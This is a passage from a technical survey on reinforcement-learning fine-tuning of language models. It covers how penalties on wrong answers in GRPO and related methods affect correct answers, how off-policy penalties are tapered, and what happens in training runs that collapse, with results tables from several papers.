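The smallest gains occurred on questions where the wrong answers were partly correct. Some were nearly complete solutions, and others gave the right result in the wrong format. In one example, the question is how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A wrong answer lists all ten primes correctly, but omits 29 from its list of odd numbers and gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct list of primes as strongly as the omission.

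Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token in a wrong answer by how much penalising it would reduce the likelihood of the correct answers in the same group. To calculate the score, NTHR compares the token with each token in the correct answers, multiplies the similarity of their hidden states by the similarity of their prediction errors, and adds up the results. Only tokens that score above a threshold get a reduced penalty, and the threshold depends on how strongly the correct answers support one another. In the prime-number example, high-scoring tokens include words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which are part of sound reasoning.

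In the single-step test, removing the penalty from these tokens increased the gain of the correct answers on every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less. Deng and colleagues then ran full training and averaged the scores on five math benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
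| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training questions | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The average improved every time, but some benchmarks are very small. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so one extra solution adds about 0.7 points to the five-benchmark average, which is most of the 0.8-point gain in the third row. The single-step results support the mechanism more strongly than these scores support its practical value.

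### Good searches that end in a wrong answer

The problem of partly correct failures is easier to measure in search agents, which are models that query a search engine, read the documents it returns, and repeat this until they answer. An agent can make a good first search and still give a wrong answer, and GRPO then penalises the search as well.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as a search agent with this method. They counted the first search in a wrong answer as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's search. The share of wrong answers with a correct first search rose steeply during training, to about 60% by step 140. As the model learned to search well, more of the penalties fell on correct searches. In single-step tests between steps 120 and 140, the correct answers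 lost probability on more than half of the questions. The team attributes the collapse of search-agent training to this loss of probability.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, extended the measurement to all intermediate steps. They counted a penalised step as likely correct if every document it retrieved also appeared in a correct answer to the same question. For Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of penalised steps met this standard, and the share was higher for earlier steps.

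Retrieving the same documents doesn't guarantee that a step was useful, so the researchers checked samples of the steps. They judged 89% of 100 likely-correct steps helpful, and a language model using the same criteria judged 83% helpful. The model also rated 17% of the steps with no matching documents as helpful, so document matching misses some good steps and includes some bad ones. The 44% figure is therefore approximate, but wrongly penalised steps are clearly common.

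The method reduces a step's penalty in proportion to its share of matching documents. If two of the three documents match, a penalty of −0.6 becomes −0.2. Repeated searches get no reduction, since the model could otherwise avoid penalties by issuing the same query again. With one other change already in place, softening the penalties raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on seven question-answering benchmarks from 52.6 to 56.3. The complete method, which also rebalances the rewards for final answers, scored 56.7. Halving the penalty on every intermediate step scored 55.1, so much of the benefit may come from lighter penalties in general rather than from identifying the right steps.

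### Shrinking the penalty where answers overlap

Lin and colleagues' method, ResRL, applies a similar idea to any text, without needing retrieved documents. It collects the hidden states of tokens in a group's correct answers and finds the main directions in which these vary. It then splits the hidden state of each token in a wrong answer into a part along these directions and a remainder. The token gets the full penalty if the remainder is large and a reduced one if it is small. ResRL scales the penalty for the whole token rather than subtracting the overlapping part of the gradient.

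The number of directions matters. With 8, the method missed much of what the answers shared, and with 128 or more it also covered features of the errors. The best results came with 64. The following averages are for six math benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Heavier weight on wrong answers | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

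The middle column is the more informative comparison, because ResRL also gives correct answers only a tenth of their usual weight. ResRL beats the simpler method in that column by 1.1 to 4.9 points on average, though not on every benchmark. On the 2024 AIME, the 8B model scored 50.8% with ResRL and 55.4% with the simpler method. ResRL also reduces the reward for very long correct answers, which may contribute to the difference.

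ResRL has a weakness at the point where two answers diverge. In the multiplication example, the text before 408 and 398 is identical, so the hidden state that predicts them is identical too. ResRL therefore treats 398 as overlapping with the correct answer and penalises it lightly, even though it is the mistake. NTHR avoids this in most cases because its score also compares the prediction errors, which usually have opposing directions when the next tokens differ. Lin and colleagues leave this comparison out of ResRL to avoid computing gradients for every token.

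### Learning from text that appears only as a bad example

Shared parameters can also carry information from penalised text into other contexts, where the model may then produce that text. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested this with passwords of 16 random tokens from a set of 26. Roger used DPO to train Pythia-160M, a small language model, to avoid 2,560 specific passwords after the word "regular", then to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse" while the penalties after "regular" continued. The other 5% appeared only as penalised examples.

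After the word "reverse", the model gave the tokens of these held-out passwords a probability 13% higher than random guessing would, on average over eight runs. To avoid the passwords, it had to store information about them, and training on the other 95% taught it to use that kind of information in reverse. Random passwords that the model had not memorised showed no such increase.

The effect was small and depended on a contrived setup. Guessing gives each token a probability of about 3.8%, and a 13% increase raises this to about 4.3%. A complete password becomes roughly seven times as likely as it would be under blind guessing, but its probability is still about 1 in 6 × 10²¹. The 13% increase was measured at the point in training when the held-out passwords were most likely. The effect required the two prefixes and a frozen second half of the network during the first round of penalties,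 and for some models it disappeared when the held-out share reached 25%. Roger used DPO because reinforcement learning would have taken much longer to make the model memorise the passwords. He expected long reinforcement learning runs to give the same result but did not test this.

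## Why is it riskier to penalise old wrong answers than fresh ones?

When a model trains on fresh answers, a wrong answer that has become unlikely rarely appears in the next batch, so it is rarely penalised again. A stored answer keeps appearing however unlikely it has become, so training can go on penalising a mistake the model no longer makes. The penalty then no longer helps, but it still has side effects on other answers.

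A small calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model can give only two answers, and the wrong one has a probability of 10%. Training penalises it with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 0.5, and does not reward the right answer. With fresh samples, the wrong answer's share of the data falls along with its probability. With a dataset collected at the start, its share stays at 10%. If each step follows the average update, the probability of the wrong answer changes like this:

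| Steps | Fresh answers | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 180,000 |
| 200 | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 4 billion |

Almost all the practical benefit of penalising a stored wrong answer comes in the first few dozen steps. However, *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeating the penalty on the same answer never weakens the gradient with respect to the logits.

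### An objective with no maximum

Le Roux and colleagues explain the problem through the quantity that training maximises. Let μ be the policy that wrote the stored answers, and let correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1. If training applies REINFORCE to these answers without importance ratios, it maximises

J = Σ μ(y) log π(y) over correct answers − Σ μ(y) log π(y) over wrong answers.

The first sum can't rise above zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. The second part has no upper limit, because log π(y) falls without end as π(y) approaches zero. If a wrong answer makes up 10% of the data, each tenfold fall in its probability adds 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 to the training objective J. The gain is the same whether the probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 or from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, but the average reward can rise by at most 0.0018 in the first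 case and 0.0000018 in the second. J can therefore keep rising long after the average reward has almost stopped improving.

The same analysis shows what the baseline does when the data are old. Le Roux and colleagues rewrite the loss, which training minimises, as

loss = constant + R⁺ KL(μ⁺ ‖ π) − R⁻ KL(μ⁻ ‖ π) − c KL(μ ‖ π).

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the distributions of correct and wrong answers in the data, R⁺ and R⁻ are their total weights, and c is the baseline. The first divergence draws the policy towards the stored correct answers, and the second drives it away from the stored wrong ones. The last term pulls the policy towards the whole dataset, mistakes included, when c is negative, and pushes it away when c is positive. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of −1 guarantees stability, but it gives wrong answers a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

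To test this, Le Roux and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The language model Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training questions. The researchers then trained the model in one pass over these solutions, which grew more out of date with every step. They used no baseline and no KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved accuracy at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the checker needed to find the result.

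Only about a third of the stored solutions were wrong, yet penalising them was enough to cause the collapse. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable, which suggests that the penalties were responsible. But it reached substantially lower accuracy than the method Le Roux and colleagues propose, which keeps the wrong solutions and limits their influence. PPO with its usual clipping avoided the collapse but learned little, because most answers soon moved outside the clipping range.

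### Weakening the penalty as the answer becomes unlikely

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) addresses this risk by weighting each wrong answer by its importance ratio π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1, where π(y) is the answer's probability under the current model and μ(y) is its probability under the model that wrote it. A stored mistake that is now a tenth as likely as when it was written gets a tenth of the penalty, and one that has become more likely gets the full penalty. Correct answers get an ordinary supervised update at full weight.

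Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective then has an upper limit, provided the weight can fall all the way to zero. If wrong answers always keep some minimum weight, however small, the objective is unbounded again.

The ratio is calculated over the whole answer, so the taper can reduce the penalty quickly. If each token in a 200-token solution becomes 2% less likely, the ratio falls to 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018, which removes nearly all the penalty. The taper doesn't apply to correct answers, because a correct answer that had become unlikely would then get almost no reinforcement and might never become likely again.

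In the standard setup, uncapped importance ratios worked as well as TOPR, which caps them at 1. But when Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of wrong answers to 60% and loosened a separate limit on the size of each update, training with uncapped ratios increased the share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%. TOPR still improved on the original model under these conditions.

With the taper in place, the best results came from surprisingly heavy penalties. Le Roux and colleagues built two datasets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10% correct answers and the other with 50%, and varied the baseline. Raising the baseline gives correct answers less weight and wrong ones more. If the true share of correct answers is s, their effective share is

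s(1 − c) / [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 + c)].

For example, a baseline of 0.6 turns a true share of 50% into an effective share of 20%. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at an effective share of 10–20% for both datasets, and fell markedly when the share exceeded 50%. The best effective share was also about 10–20% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. At these shares, the penalties start with four to nine times the total weight of the rewards. This is safe only because the taper shrinks each penalty as the wrong answer becomes less likely.

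### Keeping the baseline below the average reward

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) give the opposite advice in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AsymRE, uses no taper or importance ratios. It sets the baseline V slightly below the average reward of the stored answers, which gives rewards more total weight than penalties.

Their theorem covers a softmax with a separate logit for each answer and a fixed dataset. If V is below the average reward V_μ, training converges to

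π*(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (V_μ − V),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data, and many answers can keep some probability. If V equals the average, only the answers with the largest value of μ(y)(r(y) − V) survive, and usually there is just one. If V is higher still, the outcome depends on where training started.

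*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with three options whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. They make up 30%, 60% and 10% of a dataset. With the average reward, 0.58, as the baseline, the gradients on the three logits are −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. They stay constant because the policy-dependent part of the softmax gradient is multiplied by their sum, which is zero. The second option's logit rises fastest, so that option ends up with all the probability, although the third has a higher reward.

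Applying Arnal and colleagues' formula to the same example gives these final policies:

| Baseline | Option paying 0 | Option paying 0.8 | Option paying 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.58 (the average) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

All four policies improve on 0.58, but only the first two keep the best option. This matters if training repeats on a dataset generated by the new policy. With a baseline of 0.3, the odds of the best option against the second-best then rise by a factor of 1.4 per round, and the best option takes the lead after seven more rounds. With a baseline of 0.5, it never returns. A baseline below the average guarantees improvement, but keeping the best option can require a lower one, below 0.4 in this example.

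A baseline of 0.9 is worse because most of the updates are then penalties, and the squeezing effect shifts probability towards whatever is already likely. If training starts close enough to the worthless option, that option can end up with all the probability.

Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH. They updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers only every 250 steps. For each question, they shifted the baseline up or down from the mean reward of eight answers. Accuracy on the training questions tended to improve as the baseline approached the mean from below. With the baseline at or above the mean, accuracy on both training and test questions collapsed, and it collapsed sooner with higher baselines. In a repeated test with Llama, all seven runs with the baseline at the mean collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 made training more stable.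 Rewards were +1 and −1, so this shift corresponds to −0.05 when rewards are 1 and 0.

The timing of the damage fits the theorem, but the theorem doesn't fully explain why accuracy falls. With right-or-wrong rewards and the baseline at the mean, the surviving answer is the most common correct one in the data, so the model would still get that question right. Arnal and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the loss of diversity, since a language model has to answer many different questions. Part of the explanation is probably that those questions share parameters, which the theorem doesn't account for.

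### Where the balance tips

Huo and colleagues describe the same transition in terms of total weights. Let P be the total positive advantage in the data and Q the total size of the negative advantages. Let m₊ be the weighted average of the rewarded actions and m₋ that of the penalised ones. If Q is smaller than P, training moves towards the target

m* = m₊ + [Q / (P − Q)] (m₊ − m₋).

The penalties therefore push the policy past the average rewarded action, away from the penalised ones. Suppose a controller chooses a number, and the good choices in its data average 2 while the bad ones average 1. The target is 3 when Q is half of P, and 11 when Q is 90% of P. When Q equals P, the controller drifts without end, and when Q is larger, there is no stable resting point.

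In an artificial task where the best action lay beyond the good examples, Huo and colleagues found that moderate penalties pushed the policy somewhat past the rewarded actions and raised the reward above what rewarded examples alone achieved. Heavier penalties pushed it too far and eventually caused collapse. In a related test, removing the penalties on actions far from the current policy prevented collapse, while removing those on nearby actions hardly helped. That test used a bell-shaped distribution over continuous actions, for which the gradient keeps growing with distance. A softmax gradient has a maximum, so in language models the effect should persist without growing indefinitely.

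GRPO's mean baseline is exactly at the balance point. In the earlier group of two correct and six wrong answers, the positive and negative advantages each total 1.5 in magnitude, so the restoring force would be zero if the data were frozen. Lowering the baseline from 0.25 to 0.15 changes each correct answer's advantage to 0.85 and each wrong answer's to −0.15, so the totals become 1.7 and 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation would scale both totals equally and not change the balance.

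In ordinary GRPO, new answers replace the old ones after a few steps, so drift has little time to build up. Drift matters more when the data are hundreds of steps old, as in Arnal and colleagues' runs. Their lower baseline also has the side effect of making wrong answers slightly more likely when all eight answers to a question are wrong. The mean reward is then 0, so a baseline 0.1 lower gives each answer an advantage of +0.1. Yao and colleagues therefore interpret lowering the baseline as anchoring the model to the policy that generated the data.

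A right-or-wrong checker is meant to drive wrong answers towards zero probability, which a softmax can reach only with infinitely low logits, so the lack of a finite resting point is not a failure in itself. For the totals of 1.7 and 0.9, the formula for m* gives a probability of 2.125 for correct answers and −1.125 for wrong ones. No policy can match these values, so the logits keep moving apart even though rewards outweigh penalties. Training on correct answers alone has no finite resting point either, but its downward push on a wrong answer fades as that answer becomes unlikely. The practical concern is how a penalty that does not fade affects other answers.

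This may also be why REINFORCE collapsed on GSM8K even though only a third of the solutions were wrong. The balance applies to each question separately, and on hard questions most solutions would have been wrong. Even on easier questions, the penalties on stored wrong answers would have kept their full strength.

### A taper based on current probability

Huo and colleagues' own method, DRPO, leaves the penalty unchanged while a wrong answer is still reasonably likely and weakens it below a threshold. With D = −log π(y) under the current policy, the weight is

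exp( −λ max(0, D − D₀) / s ),

where D₀ is the threshold, λ sets how fast the weight falls and s sets the scale. If the threshold corresponds to a probability of 10% and λ/s is 1, a wrong answer with a probability of 1% gets a tenth of the penalty. Its probability still falls, but roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps instead of exponentially. The average update on fresh answers has the same 1/t decay, as in the table at the start of this section. TOPR follows the same formula with λ/s equal to 1 and the threshold set at the probability the answer had when the old policy wrote it.

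They compared the methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct trained repeatedly on one fixed collection of correct and wrong solutions, with no new answers at all:

| Method | Pass@8 | Success when always choosing the likeliest token | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.5% | 2.3% | 66.2% |
| AsymRE | 14.4% | 6.8% | 99.5% |
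| TOPR, modified version | 14.4% | 7.5% | 99.1% |
| DRPO | 15.7% | 7.6% | 99.4% |

The model trained with DPO lost much of its ability to write valid expressions, even though its training began with a short supervised stage that the others skipped. The differences among the other three methods are small. In separate trial runs with two random seeds, training on correct solutions alone reached a pass@8 of 14.0%. The results support limiting the penalties on old wrong answers in some way, but they are weak evidence for this particular taper. Huo and colleagues also show that a strong enough pull towards a reference model restores a stable equilibrium, although it leaves those penalties in place.

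### Why the baseline can matter for fresh answers too

For fresh answers, the baseline doesn't change the average update. However, training takes finite steps based on individual samples, and each step affects which answers the model samples next. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the baseline can then determine where training ends.

One experiment used three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started with a policy that strongly favoured the worst one. It compared two baselines, one 0.5 above and one 0.5 below the baseline that gives the least noisy updates. These two produce equally noisy updates, so noise can't explain any difference between their results. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best option. The runs with the lower baseline settled quickly, some of them on the second-best option.

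With a low baseline, nearly every sampled option has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely even if it is bad. The policy then samples that option more often and reinforces it further. A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat what it has just done, which slows training but keeps other options available. In a simpler test with two options, rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the zero-reward option, and larger steps made this more common.

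With fresh answers, a low baseline is therefore risky because the policy's own early choices determine its later data. Arnal and colleagues found the opposite danger with a fixed dataset, which removes this feedback but makes a high baseline risky because penalties never fade. Chung and colleagues' strongest results concern the natural policy gradient, which rescales updates so that a rare choice has a much larger effect. They also prove a more favourable result for the ordinary policy gradient with two options, so the numbers above may overstate the risk for language models.

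### Limits on old penalties in large training runs

PPO's clipping already limits the penalty on a token by stopping it once the token's probability has fallen by 20%. Yao and colleagues tested how much this contributes by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with answers of different ages. Removing the importance ratios but keeping the clipping made almost no difference, while REINFORCE without either collapsed. Widening the clipping range so that the penalty stopped only after a 60% fall made training faster without reducing stability, except when all the answers came from the initial model.

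Clipping does not limit the penalty on a token that has become more likely, so the penalty grows with the importance ratio. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem in training a program to play the video game *Honor of Kings*. The training data came from many versions of the policy, some very different from the current one. The paper's dual-clip PPO adds a second limit c, greater than 1, for negative advantages. If c is 3, a penalised action contributes no gradient once it is more than three times as likely as when the old policy chose it. This guards against a few huge updates, but it does not change the updates for actions that have become less likely, where ordinary clipping applies.

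The company DeepSeek acts on whole answers instead. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of its language models, describes a rule that drops an answer from the update if it has a negative advantage and the average of

log( π_old(token) / π(token) )

over its tokens exceeds a threshold. For example, if every token has become 10% less likely, the average is about 0.105. Correct answers stay in the update however far the policy has moved. The old probabilities come directly from the software that generated the text, so the rule also catches cases where the generating and training programs compute different probabilities for the same model. The stated reasoning is that "the model benefits the most by learning from its own mistakes", whereas mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it.

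DeepSeek reports that this rule stabilised some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable. The same report introduces several other stabilising measures, including a corrected estimate of the KL penalty, so it is hard to judge how much the rule contributed to the final model.

The Qwen team at Alibaba replaced the sharp cut-offs with a gradual one. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, multiply each token's usual gradient by

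4q(1 − q), where q = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(ρ − 1))).

Here ρ is the importance ratio and κ sets how fast the weight falls. The weight is 1 when the token's probability hasn't changed and shrinks as the probability rises or falls. The method, SAPO, uses a larger κ for penalised tokens, so old penalties fade faster than old rewards. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) tested other formulas for the gradual cut-off and got the best results with κ at 10 for rewarded tokens and 12 for penalised ones. At these settings, a token that is now half as likely keeps 2.7% of its full weight in a correct answer and 1.0% in a wrong one. *ACPO* (2026) also builds on SAPO's separate settings for rewards and penalties.

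The rules differ most for tokens whose probability has changed a lot. The following table gives the weight on the penalty for a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the old policy sampled it. The clipping range is 0.2, c is 3 and κ is 12. TOPR normally uses the ratio of the whole answer, so its row treats the token as a complete answer:

| Rule | Now 0.05 | Now 0.09 | Now 0.15 | Now 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
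| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO and GRPO clipping | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Dual-clip PPO | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| TOPR | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| SAPO | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.015 | 0.00 |

SAPO and dual-clip PPO give almost no weight to a wrong token that has become four times as likely. This does little harm if the system keeps generating new answers, because a token that has become common will soon appear in a fresh batch, where training can penalise it at full weight. With a fixed dataset there are no fresh batches, so TOPR's rule, which keeps penalising the mistake, is safer.

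Gao and colleagues argue that penalties should fade faster because the vocabulary is large. A penalty on one token raises the logits of all the others, often hundreds of thousands, and few of those are suitable. This explanation is incomplete, because most unsuitable tokens are very unlikely, and the squeezing effect tends to take probability away from such tokens.

The practical evidence for separate settings comes from training runs by Gao and colleagues, in which a larger κ for penalised tokens made early collapse much less likely. Training stayed stable for longer with SAPO than with GRPO and reached higher accuracy, but they acknowledge that all the methods they compared may eventually become unstable. The team also used SAPO to train its Qwen3-VL models, which process both images and text.

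## What happens in training runs that collapse, and are the wrong answers to blame?

Penalties on wrong answers contribute to many collapses, but in the best-controlled tests they did not cause collapse on their own. When researchers kept the penalties and removed a small numerical error elsewhere in the system, training stayed stable. Removing the penalties has also prevented collapse in several settings, so the penalties and the error may well cause it together.

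### Random text and repeated text

In a high-entropy collapse, the model spreads its probability over too many tokens and writes random, off-topic text. In a low-entropy collapse, it puts almost all its probability on a few tokens and repeats them.

A single run can collapse in two stages. Wu and colleagues found that their search agents first wrote mixtures of letters and stray symbols, then repeated a single item over and over, often the marker that opens the model's reasoning. Entropy rose in the first stage and fell in the second, so falling entropy late in a run can mean the text is getting worse. They compare the second stage to the squeezing effect.

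The collapse step is the first step at which the reward drops below 80% of its peak and stays there for five steps. By this measure, standard GRPO collapsed at step 58 of 205 with Qwen2.5-7B, at step 40 of 205 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and at step 292 of 410 with Qwen2.5-3B.

The reward can keep rising after a training run has started to fail. Deng and colleagues tracked the probability of correct answers while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Search-R1, a program for training search agents. At first this probability hardly changed while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, it fell slowly, but the reward kept rising and the gradients looked normal. After step 120, the probability dropped quickly, the gradients grew very large, and the reward fell. Entropy rose slowly at first and then steeply. Answer length and the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant, so neither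 helped reveal the problem.

### Training on one class of token at a time

YSS and colleagues tested which updates cause collapse by training on only one class of token at a time. They divided tokens by whether the answer had a positive or negative advantage and by whether the token was a peak or a valley (roughly, likely or unlikely for its position). The models trained on math problems, with these results:

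| Tokens used | Entropy | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded peaks | Falls | Stable, but soon plateaus | Stable, but below the best runs |
| Rewarded valleys | Rises | Collapses | Collapses immediately |
| Penalised peaks | Rises | Collapses | Collapses immediately |
| Penalised valleys | Falls | Improves, then collapses | Does not collapse immediately |

Training on either of two classes of tokens made both models collapse, and one of those classes consists entirely of rewarded tokens. A model trained only on that class drifts towards random text, so collapse doesn't require penalties. YSS and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B resisted the last kind of collapse because its entropy started lower.

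Combining classes gave different results. Training on all rewarded tokens was stable and worked about as well as DAPO, a GRPO variant with separate clipping limits for rises and falls in probability. Training on all penalised tokens improved SmolLM3-3B quickly, but the run later collapsed. Training on the peaks of both signs collapsed quickly, while training on the valleys of both signs was more stable. With Qwen3-4B, training on the valleys alone did as well as ordinary DAPO, even though they include penalised tokens.

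These experiments directly change the updates, so they are stronger evidence than a graph of entropy during an ordinary run. But they also remove updates that would normally offset one another, so a class of updates that causes collapse when used alone may be harmless when combined with the others.

There is also a puzzle in the result for penalties alone. Suppose the model solves a question with probability q, and the baseline is q. With fresh answers, the correct ones contribute an average gradient of (1 − q)∇q and the wrong ones contribute q∇q, which add up to ∇q. Both parts point towards a higher solve rate. This fits the quick early improvement from penalties alone, but it means that the later collapse needs some further cause, such as noisy batches, old answers or numerical errors. (The argument doesn't apply to the peak and valley classes, because selecting tokens by their probability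 changes the average direction.)

### When penalties outweigh rewards in search agents

Wu and colleagues found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of a standard GRPO run. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but failed answers with more tokens or search steps can contribute more to the update.

A model that is breaking down also fails more often, so the correlation doesn't show that the imbalance causes collapse. Wu and colleagues therefore varied the imbalance directly. In each group, they multiplied the positive advantages in the final-answer step by a factor that made their total match that of the negative ones. They then tried larger and smaller factors on Qwen2.5-3B, with their other changes switched off. Exact balance gave the best results. With smaller factors, the text deteriorated and training eventually collapsed, while larger factors kept training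 stable but the reward levelled off lower.

This is good evidence that the balance matters, but it was not the only factor. Qwen2.5-7B normally writes a marker before each stretch of reasoning, in correct and wrong answers alike, so the marker receives many conflicting updates. Clipping affected each of the marker's two main tokens more than 5,000 times, and no other token more than 102 times. A simpler change, supplying the marker in the prompt so that training no longer adjusted it, was enough to prevent collapse for the whole run. About 7.4% of outputs were still nearly nonsensical, as measured by how improbable the text was. Adding softer penalties for useful searches lowered this to 6.7%, and then rebalancing the final step lowered it to zero.

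*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the balance between successful and failed answers might matter. When most answers in a group fail, the penalties take a lot of probability away from the sampled tokens, and there are too few rewards to redirect it all, so it scatters over the vocabulary. This is plausible when the penalised tokens are likely ones, as most sampled tokens are, but penalties on unlikely tokens tend to concentrate probability instead. The method triples the advantages of successful answers, but it also generates corrected versions of failed answers and makes other changes, so we can't tell how much the extra weight contributes to its stability.

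### Protecting the probability of correct answers

In their Search-R1 study, Deng and colleagues argue that the collapse reinforces itself. Penalties on wrong answers also lower the probability of similar correct answers. The model becomes less confident, and later penalties have larger effects because its answers are now less likely. Retrieved documents make this worse because the model didn't write them and assigns lower probabilities to its own text after reading them. The model assigned lower probabilities to answers that contained more searches.

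The first search degraded most. The model initially gave it a higher probability than the second search, but by about training step 110 the order had reversed. Later, before the reward had fully collapsed, the model began to write random tokens in the first search.

To break the loop, they added a cost that applies only when an answer with a zero or positive advantage loses probability. The method checks each search step, or the final answer, as a whole. If its total log-probability has fallen, the cost is the sum of the falls in its individual tokens. They varied the strength of this cost on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

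| Strength | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collapse around step 200 |
| 0.01 | Collapse around step 220 |
| 0.2 | No collapse in the 500 steps shown |

The same penalty prevented collapse in all four models tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Without it, all four collapsed within 300 steps. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 48.0%. The 35.0% comes from the original Search-R1 work and was measured at the best checkpoint before collapse, so the gain reflects longer useful training as well as any improvement per step.

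Wu and colleagues found that this remedy prevented collapse in their own setup with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but Qwen2.5-3B never started learning properly, perhaps because the remedy limited exploration too much. They also report that an ordinary KL penalty did not prevent collapse.

Protecting correct answers clearly helps, so these runs probably fail partly because correct answers lose probability. It is harder to conclude that wrong answers start the process, because the added penalty limits how far the policy moves from its previous version on good answers and so would also counteract a loss caused by numerical errors. Deng and colleagues point out in reply that PPO is comparatively stable on the same task, which a purely numerical explanation would have to account for. This is a fair objection, but PPO also calculates its advantages differently and could be less sensitive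 to the same errors.

### Length penalties and answers that become too short

Some training programs reward shorter answers to save computation, and this can cause a third kind of collapse, in which the answers become too short to hold the necessary reasoning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps, in groups of 16 answers. Correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. Wrong answers received a penalty that depended on their length, with a weight β. The final results on 500 math problems were:

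| Setting | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| β = 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a non-zero β, the added penalty on wrong answers, collapsed, but so did one of the two runs with β set to zero. If each run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of β, all three would still collapse one time in eight. GRPO without length terms, which penalises wrong answers in the usual way, was still at 88.8% accuracy after 1,000 steps. The length terms are therefore the more likely cause, and the ordinary penalty on wrong answers did no visible damage here.

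A very small length penalty can matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can give a trivial difference the same weight as a real one. In a group of two wrong answers with 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, and with β at 0.01, the rewards differ by only about 0.001. After the division, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. The division keeps advantages below 4 in a group of 16, although Lee and colleagues say they can grow without limit.

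This happens only when a group's answers are all wrong or all right. For a question the model solves 20% of the time, 2.8% of groups of 16 are entirely wrong. For a question it solves 90% of the time, about 19% are entirely right, and the longer answers in those groups become negative samples despite being correct. That may be how the second run without a penalty on wrong answers collapsed.

Lee and colleagues argue that the penalty pushes wrong answers to become shorter, but the formula they list for these runs subtracts β(1 − length/maximum), which penalises short wrong answers the most. If the formula is right, the pressure to shorten came from the bonus on correct answers. In another run, they penalised every extra token equally in correct and wrong answers. That run also collapsed, with 68.0% accuracy and an average of 561 tokens, but it can't separate the effect of rewarding short correct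 answers from that of penalising long wrong ones.

The share of groups whose rewards were all identical was a useful warning sign of collapse. In the runs that collapsed, it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35%.

### Same parameters, different probabilities

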